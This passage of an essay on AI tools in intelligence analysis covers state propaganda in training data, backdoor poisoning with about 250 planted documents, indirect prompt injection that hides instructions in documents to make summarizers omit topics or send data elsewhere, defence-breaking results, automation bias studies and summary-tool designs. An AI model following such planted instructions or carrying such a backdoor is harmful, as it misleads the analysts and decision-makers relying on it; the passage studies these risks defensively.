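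A developer who blocks government websites would miss most of this text. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one large training collection to state-coordinated articles, but only 12% of the matches, or about 0.2% of the Chinese documents, came from known government or news sites. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a different collection by web address and also found that state media made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Searching by address therefore seems to find about an eighth as much state-coordinated material as matching the text does.

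In the study of 136 countries, the share of English-language state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This figure is easy to misread, because much of the late rise happened when independent public broadcasters blocked web crawlers from copying their pages. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, though their share is much higher in some smaller languages, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur. When the researchers gave models a country's state media before asking about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims.

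An attacker with a narrower aim may need very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. This held for every model size they tested, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

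In the main experiments, the trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish. Making a model describe one navy's actions as harmless, without any trigger, is a different and probably harder task, so we can't infer from the figure of 250 how many articles would change a model's account of a conflict. DFRLab calls the largest model tested very large, but leading commercial models are far larger.

A few developers filter propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, and believed they were the first to do so. Agencies that buy commercial models cannot choose the training text, but they can ask models from different countries and developers the same questions and look more closely where the answers differ.

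### Instructions hidden in documents

Indirect prompt injection means planting text in a document so that a model reading it treats the text as an instruction. The planted text may be invisible to a human reader. It might direct the model to leave out a subject, to describe a source as reliable or, if the model can use other software, to send information elsewhere.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the analyst's request and the retrieved documents as one stream of text. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a website form. Programmers can reliably stop SQL injection by separating commands from data. Models have no such internal separation, so the Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advised designers to limit the damage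 a manipulated model can do.

In October 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported breaking 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, by adapting its attacks to each one. In the original tests of most of those defences, attacks had success rates near zero. In November 2025 Anthropic published results for its Claude Opus 4.5 model on a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which a single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time and at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. Newer models may resist better, but a government could make hundreds of attempts by planting hundreds of documents.

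Agencies have little public evidence about tools built for their work. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested AI agents for open-source intelligence only when nobody was trying to mislead the agents.

Limiting what a model can do works well for an assistant that could send emails or delete files. It protects a summarizer less, because the adversary wants to change the summary. Before the model reads a page, an agency could remove any text that a human reader cannot see. It could also regenerate the summary with each document left out in turn. If the ferries reappear in the summary when one web page is left out, the analyst should open that page. This check takes 20 extra runs for 20 documents, and it would fail if several pages carried the same instruction.

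### Learning what triage ignores

An adversary who knows what attracts attention can avoid doing it. In 1995 American officials showed India satellite evidence of its preparations for a nuclear test, to persuade it to stop. India learned what had given it away, and in May 1998 it hid its work so well that its tests surprised the CIA. An adversary might similarly learn which words or accounts raise a score in triage software and avoid using them.

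An adversary can make a warning sign look ordinary by repeating it. Egypt called up and released reservists repeatedly in 1973, so the call-up before the October attack looked like another exercise. A classifier trained on analysts' past decisions would learn to discount the next call-up too, because the analysts would have marked each earlier one as unimportant.

An adversary can also do the opposite and set off too many alarms. In the earlier example, software flagged about 1,009 of 100,000 items a day, nine or ten of them important. If the adversary added 10,000 false posts a day that the software also flagged, a team that could read only 1,009 flagged items would find, on average, fewer than one important item a day. Alyukov and colleagues mention a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories.

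An agency can make its system harder for an adversary to learn by keeping the scoring rules secret, changing them from time to time, and having someone read a random sample of low-scoring items.

### Forged material in a crisis

An adversary can forge the evidence itself, and examples appeared within days of the start of the 2026 war with Iran. The Debrief's *Disinformation Surges Online as Iran War Fuels Viral False Claims* describes an image of the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* in flames. The image appeared to be AI-generated because defensive equipment was missing or in the wrong place. US Central Command said that Iran had fired missiles at the carrier but that none had come close. Other posts presented an October 2024 fire in Tel Aviv as new.

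Central Command also denied a report, carried by several news outlets, that an American F-15E had crashed in Iran. The rumour was plausible because Kuwait's air defences had recently shot down three F-15Es by mistake. Central Command had its own reasons to deny losses, so an analyst in a neutral country would have wanted other evidence.

Each of these claims needed a different check. Searching for earlier copies of an image can expose a reused photograph, but not a newly generated one. Comparing the ship's equipment with reference photographs exposed this forgery, but better image generators will make fewer such mistakes. Neither check helps with a rumour that arrives as text. A summary reading "Iran says it hit the carrier" would be faithful to its source but would still mislead anyone who had not seen the denial.

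The social media platform X responded by suspending creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated war videos without saying so. This may discourage people who post such videos for money, but it gives a government little reason to stop.

A crisis makes most of these methods more effective. Data voids grow because places that few people had written about become important, and reporters often cannot reach them. The chatbots NPR tested did well on claims that had already been fact-checked, but in the first hours of a war, new claims have not been fact-checked yet.

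Planted articles are also harder to notice when the volume of material rises quickly. In the forecasting study described earlier, the collection of news articles on the Iran war grew more than tenfold in about a week.

Short deadlines help an adversary most, because a false report only has to go uncorrected until someone acts on it. The invented hot-dog championship reached chatbots in less than a day. A correction the next morning is too late if commanders must decide that evening.

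### Old deceptions and secret sources

Intelligence services deceived one another long before anyone used software to process news. In 1943 British officers left a corpse carrying false letters where the Germans would learn of it, to suggest that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily. Juan Pujol, a double agent whom the British called Garbo, reported to Germany on behalf of 27 sub-agents who did not exist. His network was deliberate circular reporting, and the 437 links that Miller counted served a similar purpose.

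An adversary can now produce false reports in volume with far less effort than Pujol, who had to invent his agents and write their reports himself. It can also put instructions in a document that the reader's software may follow. Finally, it can test a deception in advance. The British knew Germany believed their stories partly from reading German messages. An adversary today can put the analyst's likely question to the same commercial model the agency uses and rewrite its articles until the answer suits it. This test is imperfect because the agency's version may search different documents.

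Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, reports that Chinese military researchers worry about competitors using AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. She adds that Chinese services could do the same to the West.

Secret sources protect an all-source analyst when they observe the matter directly. A satellite image of the carrier sailing normally would outweigh any number of posts about its sinking, and an intercepted order to the ferry company would outweigh 400 articles about repairs. To mislead the analyst, an adversary would have to deceive several kinds of collection at once, which is far harder than filling a website with false articles.

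This protection has gaps where the danger is greatest. Topics with the least open coverage may also have the least secret coverage, since an agency is unlikely to have an agent in a small port that nobody expected to matter. Osiris, the CIA's open-source tool, works on unclassified material, so its summaries can be compared with secret reporting only after they are written. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot had both public and secret material and still got the cargo wrong.

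Secret sources can also be part of the deception. Germany trusted Pujol because he was a secret source, and the Western services that relied on Curveball could not easily test what he told them. Secret sources can also repeat planted news. If a planted article persuades a foreign diplomat that the ferries need repairs, and an agency intercepts his cable repeating the claim, the analyst will see an open source and a secret one that agree, although both trace back to the navy. Robert Dover, an intelligence scholar writing for the think tank Centrum Balticum, recommends attaching a testable log to every phase of an assessment and trying to poison the system to see whether it copes. A log would help here only if it recorded where the diplomat heard about the repairs.

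## How often do analysts catch the machine's errors?

An invented detail or a planted report does little harm if the analyst notices it in time, so agencies reassure the public that a person reviews what the software produces. Having a reviewer does not guarantee that errors are found. Researchers can measure how many people catch by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

Reviewers can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over their own checks or contrary evidence. They can also fail through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it better than their own judgement.

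Accepting a machine's errors and rejecting its correct answers have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, American Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft, and their crews routinely left the automated settings on. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that answer.

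| | The analyst accepts the output | The analyst rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right | Good use | Algorithm aversion |
| The output is wrong | Automation bias | A caught error |

An analyst who catches most of a tool's errors can still make its output less accurate. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are right. An analyst who accepts everything passes on all 950. A more sceptical analyst corrects 40 of the 50 errors, but she also mistakes a tenth of the right claims for errors and replaces them with wrong ones, so she passes on only 895 right claims.

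The sceptic does better if she checks the source whenever she doubts a claim, because her 95 false alarms then take up time without making her less accurate. She may also do better if the errors she removes are the dangerous ones, since one false claim about nuclear parts could matter more than 95 wrong dates.

### Analysts' record without a machine

Reviewers make their own errors of judgement, but the largest public record of such errors in finished intelligence is fairly encouraging. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The unit's analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely", and subject experts later established what had happened.

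The analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to check and forecasts without a number, but treating either group as uncertain guesses would have raised the average score to no more than 0.097.

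Officials who answered quickly did much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each official judged the likelihood of 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time.

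The first gap is 33 percentage points and the second is 22, so the officials were especially prone to believing false statements. This tendency is a problem for anyone whose job is to catch a model's fabrications.

These results are compatible because the tasks were different. The Canadians wrote about their own subjects in finished reports, while the officials answered a survey from intuition. An analyst who skims a machine summary before a meeting is probably working more like the officials, though neither study tested that.

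Few agencies could say which pattern fits their own staff. Most intelligence organizations do not track how accurate their forecasts are (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*). Without that record, an agency cannot tell whether a new tool has made its analysts better or worse.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, relied on advice. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which they believed came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

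People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people who knew a little, then fell to 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust the technology but not enough to recognize its limits. These rates are weaker evidence of automation bias than they appear, because people should change their answers when the advice is good.

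Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the errors. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the correct answer from the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, the survey participants switched to it an estimated 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

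Those figures probably understate how often bad advice misleads people. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but it seems to have counted nearly every round with AI advice. Each person had five easy rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which would produce about 1,560 rounds with advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The paper reports 1,592 and 516. If it did count nearly all of them, someone who had already picked the wrong answer and kept it would count as having resisted the wrong advice.

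In the practice rounds, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, wrong advice persuaded about 35% of the public and 11% of the cadets who started with a correct answer to abandon it. By this rough estimate, the cadets would still have done much better, but the public's failure rate would be nearly twice the uncorrected figure.

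The same problem affects the paper's result on algorithm aversion. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all rounds. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so people would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations. Many of them had probably already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change.

Neither experiment tested errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Triage produces this kind of error. An analyst can reject a bad summary, but she can't correct a ranking that places the dock worker's post so low that she never sees it.

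Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to check factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanation. This reading task is closer to an analyst's work than matching aircraft shapes. The workers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages, especially when the stakes are high.

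These workers were not analysts, and models now make fewer mistakes than in 2023. But a better model mainly reduces the number of wrong explanations. The remaining ones are not necessarily easier to recognize, and may be harder if the model also writes more convincingly.

### What is known about intelligence staff

The evidence on working intelligence staff is mostly interviews and professional opinion. The best of it comes from a study that Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed intelligence staff, ran focus groups and took senior officials through a simulated scenario.

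The decision-makers generally trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. They also trusted it more when non-AI sources supported its findings. The data cover what officials told researchers and how they reacted in an exercise, but do not include a count of errors caught.

Both preferences are sensible, but errors can still get through. In the Chinese ship case, the chatbot failed at identification, the task officials were more willing to trust it with. Support from another source helps only if that source is independent.

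Hughes and colleagues found that decision-makers' technical knowledge varied greatly. They assigned responsibility for evaluating a tool's error rates to the intelligence organization that produces the assessment. This makes sense because a policymaker who delegates the observation and interpretation of foreign events, as Martin describes, has little chance of noticing that a summary has misreported those events.

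The study also recommended optional briefings on AI before important decisions, and suggested that officials might no longer need them as they grew more comfortable with the technology. But people can become comfortable with a tool without learning how often it is wrong, so comfort is a poor reason to stop the briefings.

American sources offer recommendations more than measurements. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts can anticipate a system's errors if they understand the limits of its training data. For example, an analyst who knows that a classifier learned mostly from European satellite images would check its output on images of North Africa more carefully. The researchers do not report how many errors such an analyst would catch.

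Pfaff warns in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when deadlines are short or workloads heavy. This is a professional opinion, but it is plausible, and the experiments on other groups partly support it.

### Polished text and official labels

People often detect errors by noticing that something looks wrong. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of chatbots. Of those who had noticed a hallucination, 58% said they recognized it by the poor quality of the content. A survey like this can't measure how many hallucinations went unnoticed because the content looked good.

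In experiments that Ryser and colleagues review, people trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not the answers were accurate. Adding references also raised trust, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Trust usually fell once people checked the references, but checking seems to be uncommon. In one global survey that Ryser and colleagues cite, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it.

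Analysts may also find it harder to notice machine involvement if a person did part of the writing. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers who knew machine learning, more than 80% of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one, judged summaries of research papers. Some summaries were written by people, some were written by a model from the full paper, and some were written by people and then edited by a model.

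In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers could not reliably tell which summaries a model had written or edited, although they were confident in their guesses. They rated the model-edited summaries highest for trustworthiness, clarity and conciseness, and the fully machine-written ones lowest. The model was small and old, so a current one might close that gap. The study measured trust and did not plant errors for readers to find. Still, the results suggest that an analyst who uses a model to polish a doubtful finding could make it more persuasive without adding evidence.

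An official label can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues told cadets in some rounds that their adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and in others that testing was still under way. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice with the stronger description and 4.6% of the time after advice with the weaker one. The researchers took this as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

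In this experiment, the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, so the tool's description was unrelated to its accuracy, but the cadets had no way of knowing that. In real life, the description might be a good reason to trust a tool, since a well-tested one should be more accurate. The standard format of the report on the Chinese ship may have given its readers a similar false assurance.

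Analysts miss some errors because the machine's output matches what they expect. Nicholas Clark, a retired colonel and former special operations intelligence officer, gives a small example in CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. Google's AI tool produced the false statement that "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cat" uses every letter of the alphabet. The original sentence ends in "dog", and replacing it with "cat" removes the D and the G. A reader who remembers the original could easily overlook the mistake. An analyst who already believes that Iraq has mobile weapons plants could just as easily accept a summary that invents one.

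### Short deadlines and rare errors

Time pressure should make people rely more on advice, but the evidence in a military setting is indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who received AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both time limits and more heavily obscured aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the increase the time limits caused.

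Faster tools also leave fewer people to check each item. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit of 20 people that used the Maven targeting system and performed about as well as a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. The older cell had more points at which someone might have asked where a target came from, though its work was not 100 times more careful, since software now does many of those people's jobs well.

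When a machine rarely makes mistakes, analysts have less reason to keep looking for them. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

If one sentence in 200 is wrong, an analyst who reviews 40 sentences a day would meet one error every five working days on average. In the aircraft experiments, about half of the recommendations were wrong, so an analyst using a good summarizer would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

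Making the tool more accurate is still worthwhile. If 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of them, 10 errors get through. If a better model makes only 10 errors in 1,000 claims, at most 10 get through, even if the reviewer stops catching any. But in that case the agency would be paying for a review that catches nothing, and commanders might still treat it as a safeguard.

### Losing practice with raw reports

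Analysts learn to notice a missing caveat by reading reports that contain caveats. An analyst who leaves most of that reading to software may eventually lose the skill she needs to check the software. Hughes and colleagues cite an estimate that an analyst could save more than 45 days a year by leaving tasks such as transcription and research to AI. Some of that work is drudgery, but some of it teaches analysts about their sources.

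Pfaff also worries that junior analysts who take their questions to a model will have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to think analytically. Warren and colleagues recommend that the Air Force plan to limit the loss of analytic skills, in part with datasets for training analysts to recognize useful material themselves. These are professional judgements about a risk, not measurements of lost skills.

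Clark relies on an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, who asked three groups to write essays with ChatGPT, with Google search or with no assistance. According to Clark, the ChatGPT users had the lowest brain activity and the weakest results, and they copied and pasted more as the study went on. The increase in copying fits the concern about lost practice. But one would expect low brain activity when a machine does part of a task, so it does not show that the person has lost an ability.

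The Canadian forecasts provide some indirect evidence that experience matters. Mandel and Barnes measured how well analysts separated events that happened from those that did not. If you pick one event of each kind at random, there is about a 95% chance that a senior analyst gave the higher probability to the one that happened, compared with 91% for a junior analyst.

Reading raw reports may explain only part of that difference, because agencies tend to promote people who are good at the job and weaker analysts may leave. Software could also help analysts gain experience if they spent the time it saves reading important cables in full. That depends on their managers, who may ask for more reports instead when under pressure.

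### Does training help?

Some results suggest that people can improve quickly. In the study of NATO officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. Training may also help explain the cadets' low rate of following wrong advice, since they had taken courses on military decision-making and on working with AI.

It is unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from that training. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did. They also scored higher on the researchers' index of AI background, but within the combined sample that index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

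Horowitz and Kahn found that, among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the algorithm's advice more accurately. They got nearly 70% of such decisions right, compared with about 50% for those with the least background. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped these participants decide when to follow the advice, which is more useful than general suspicion.

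A simple automated correction can also improve forecasts that people have already made. Mandel and Barnes applied a formula that moves probabilities away from 50%, turning 75% into about 92%. This cut the analysts' average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose the strength of the correction using the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. The same formula would have made the overconfident NATO officials' calibration worse.

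*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes intelligence training for warning analysts about overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence. It raises the concern that general warnings just make analysts more hesitant about everything, which gives decision-makers vaguer assessments. This is a good reason to measure whether analysts are overconfident or underconfident before training them.

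Warnings about AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a course persuades the sceptical analyst from the earlier example to distrust the tool even more. She now catches 45 of the 50 errors (90%) instead of 40 (80%), but she also rejects 190 of the right claims instead of 95. If she still replaces the right claims she rejects with wrong ones, she passes on 805 right claims instead of 895. A course that taught her which claims to look up would serve her better.

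## What should the tool show so that analysts stay calibrated?

An analyst can check a doubtful claim against its source only if the tool identifies that source. A one-line summary leaves this out, along with the source's doubts, the number of independent sources and any conflicting reports. Designers can add all of it back, but each addition takes time to read, and summaries are supposed to save time.

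Three rounds of summary reduced the invented report about Karsk airbase to "Extra fuel deliveries at Karsk airbase suggest preparations for an attack." A tool that kept the parts separate could show this instead:

| Field | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Claim | Tankers delivered extra jet fuel on Tuesday night |
| Source | One new source, repeating what his cousin saw; access untested |
| Other explanation | The base stocks up for its air show each June |
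| Conflicting evidence | Satellite images from Wednesday show nothing unusual at the depot |
| Likelihood of an attack this month | Almost no chance (1–5%), as before this report |
| Confidence | Low, because nobody has tested the source |

### A link from every claim to its source

Software builds source links by splitting each report into numbered passages and requiring the model to attach a passage number and a short quotation to every sentence it writes. An ordinary program, not a language model, then searches the passage for the quotation and flags the sentence if the words aren't there. When the analyst clicks on a sentence, the tool opens the report at that passage. This design is mainly meant to catch invented or misattributed claims. It doesn't catch omissions, because the links cover only what the summary includes.

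Recent models are good at quoting their sources. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how many of a model's clinical claims came with a word-for-word quotation from the source. The rate was about 98% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For the older GPT-4.1 mini, it was between 34% and 63%, depending on how close the quotation had to be to the claim.

A genuine quotation can mislead. "He thought it was for an attack" appears word for word in the Karsk report and seems to support the minister's line, but the same sentence also mentions the air show. The tool should therefore show the whole paragraph, not just the matching words.

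A citation can link to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time.

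Tests of citation accuracy give different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40% to 68% of citations from three AI search engines were accurate, and at best 79% of those from "deep research" tools, which search at length before writing. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reported 78% to 94% accuracy for such tools. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on biomedical questions, only 4% to 41% of the real papers cited by three open-weight models fully supported the claim.

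Part of this spread comes from how citations were graded. The *OpenBioRQ* graders read only each paper's title and abstract, so they would have missed support in the body. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some of the errors they counted may be links the models never made. Machine graders can also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a model and human researchers agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. When they disagreed about whether a claim was fully supported, the model was usually more lenient.

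The models also did worse when they searched more. When Onweller and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 only two tool calls, such as searches, the cited pages supported its claims 79% of the time, compared with 17% at 150 calls. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. This is a problem for agencies, which want these tools because there is too much to read.

A citation may not show where a sentence came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found that whether a model attaches a citation is separate from whether the cited passage is the statement's source. A model might write a sentence from memory and then attach a document on the same subject.

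Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame*, traced where these errors start. They studied three open-source research tools, each a chain of AI agents that search, take notes and write. For most agents, they compared about 200 sentences of output with the material the agent had received. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences, while one that summarized all the documents returned by a search made mistakes in 62%. Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations rather than false statements, and the automatic grader matched human verdicts only 76% of the time, but these caveats can't explain such a large gap.

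An agency could have its tool summarize each report separately, then write the final text from the original passages instead of those summaries. Hirsch and colleagues tried something similar by giving the writing agent raw extracts and telling it to avoid uncited information. As a result, the share of claims backed by their citations rose 5%.

Links also require the agency to store a copy of every linked page, because web pages change and disappear. Readers without clearance for a secret report cannot open it, so they need a description of the source instead. Links help only the minority of users who check what AI tells them.

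### Caveats, copies and contradictions

The safest way to preserve a caveat is to keep the model from rewriting it. When an officer files a report, the tool can store the description and rating of the source in fields separate from the text. The model condenses the text, and ordinary software copies those fields beside every sentence that draws on the report, in every later summary. This is meant to prevent what happened to Curveball's reporting, where "a single source suggests" became "we know".

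The evidence for this design is indirect. Zeng's weak model lost fewer facts in later hand-offs when it used a form with fixed fields, but those facts included no caveats. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool that goes further by breaking documents into the parts of an argument, such as a claim, the evidence for it, the limits on it and the conditions under which it would fail. The extracted parts stay fixed while the user works, and the model's proposed changes take effect only if the user accepts them.

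Four experts in consulting, product development, law and immunology tried GroundWork. They distinguished the role a piece of evidence plays in an argument from its standing, which depended on things like its authority and how recent it was. An intelligence tool would need to show both. For example, the mechanic's report is relevant to an attack but weak. The trial had four participants, none from an intelligence agency, and no comparison group, so it can't show that such a tool improves anyone's judgement.

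Too many caveats can be as bad as too few. If 50 of a summary's 60 sentences carry the label "untested source", the analyst will probably stop noticing it. Designers could limit prominent labels to the sentences that support a main conclusion, though someone would then have to decide which sentences those are.

The tool should group reports by origin to help analysts spot circular reporting. Software can compare wording, reposts, links, publication times and news agency credits, then display a count such as "60 posts, 1 known origin". For secret reports, it needs a code for each source that intelligence services are willing to share. The agencies lacked such codes for much of the reporting on Iraq.

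Often the software can't determine whether two reports share an origin, and it should show analysts when that is the case. In the earlier calculation, five warnings raised the chance of an attack to 6% if they all copied one source and to 83% if they were independent. A tool that can't tell which is true should show both figures, because a confident guess either way would mislead analysts. Wrongly grouping reports from independent witnesses also discards real confirmation.

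When sources disagree, the tool should show the disagreement rather than try to resolve it, because models are weak at reconciling contradictory sources. If one report counts 40 tanks and another counts 4, the screen can put the two counts side by side, each with its source and time, and leave the analyst to find out why they differ. Showing claims side by side can make them look equally credible, so each needs its source rating beside it. A denial from a government that shelled a town, for example, does not deserve the same weight as photographs of the damage.

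### Ranges, confidence and refusing to answer

A single number such as 70% usually suggests more precision than the evidence supports. A tool can instead show a range, produced by asking the model the same question several times with the documents reordered or one left out. This exposes unstable answers but understates the real uncertainty, because a model can answer 70% every time and be wrong each time for the same reason. If the agency has enough past outcomes, they are a better guide to how wide the range should be.

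Where the tool shows the numerical range for a probability word affects how accurately people interpret the word. In a 2019 experiment, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the probability words of ICD 203. Some saw the range in brackets after the word, some could open a table of ranges, some could hover over the word to see its range, and some got no help. On average, people's interpretations matched the official range 66% of the time with brackets and 32% with no help. Only the brackets produced a substantial improvement, and they add just a few characters to a sentence.

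The tool should show confidence on its own line with a reason, as in the Karsk table. An analyst can't act on "low" alone, but "low, because nobody has tested the source" gives the analyst a question to ask the officer who met him.

Expressing doubt in words also changes how people use an answer. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The hedges reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it. Such phrases would not help if a model attached them equally to right and wrong answers.

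The strongest way for a tool to express doubt is to decline to answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 15% to 20% or more of the claims in chatbots' answers could not be traced to any page the search returned, and that these claims were less factual than the rest. A tool would remove many such claims if it left out every sentence that no retrieved passage supports. If nothing remained, it would answer, "No document in this collection covers the question."

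A tool that refuses questions it can't answer may also refuse some that it could. Suppose analysts ask 100 questions, 30 of which have no answer in the collection. A cautious tool correctly refuses 25 of those 30 but also refuses 10 of the 70 it could have answered. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the analysts do next. If they search by hand, they lose some time. If they take "no document" to mean "no threat", the 10 mistaken refusals could do more harm than the 25 made-up answers would have.

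Early warnings also rest on little evidence, almost by definition. The dock worker's post was a single third-hand remark, and a rule requiring two independent sources would have hidden it. The tool can instead show the post, label it as unsupported by other evidence, and give no judgment on whether the navy is preparing an invasion.

### Asking the analyst first

Some designs change when the tool shows its estimate rather than what it shows. The analyst might have to write down her own estimate first, wait a few seconds, or ask to see the tool's. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing because they push people to think before accepting advice.

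In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three forcing designs, which are meant to make people think about advice before accepting it. In the study, 199 people made decisions about nutrition with advice from a simulated AI. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with designs that only showed an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. An agency that chose its software by user satisfaction would probably reject the designs that best reduce over-reliance.

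Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also make people too reluctant to accept it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion, and they rated its advice as less useful. Recording an answer first did not slow them down, which is encouraging for busy offices, though the study was small.

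People who decide before seeing a recommendation can still be misled by bad advice. In the aircraft experiments, participants answered first, and some still abandoned a correct answer after seeing the recommendation.

It also seems better to ask for the analyst's estimate after she has read a handful of original reports and before she opens the machine's draft. In Heuer's blurred-picture example, people who guessed early held on to their guess, so an analyst who commits herself before reading anything may defend a hunch. She can't make her own estimate for 20,000 items a day, but she could for the three or four judgements that will reach a minister. The agency would also have two dated estimates for each question, which it could later compare with the outcome.

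### A tool that argues back

Structured techniques for challenging a favoured explanation are much older than language models. Heuer devised the best-known, analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. For the invented brigades near the border, it looks like this:

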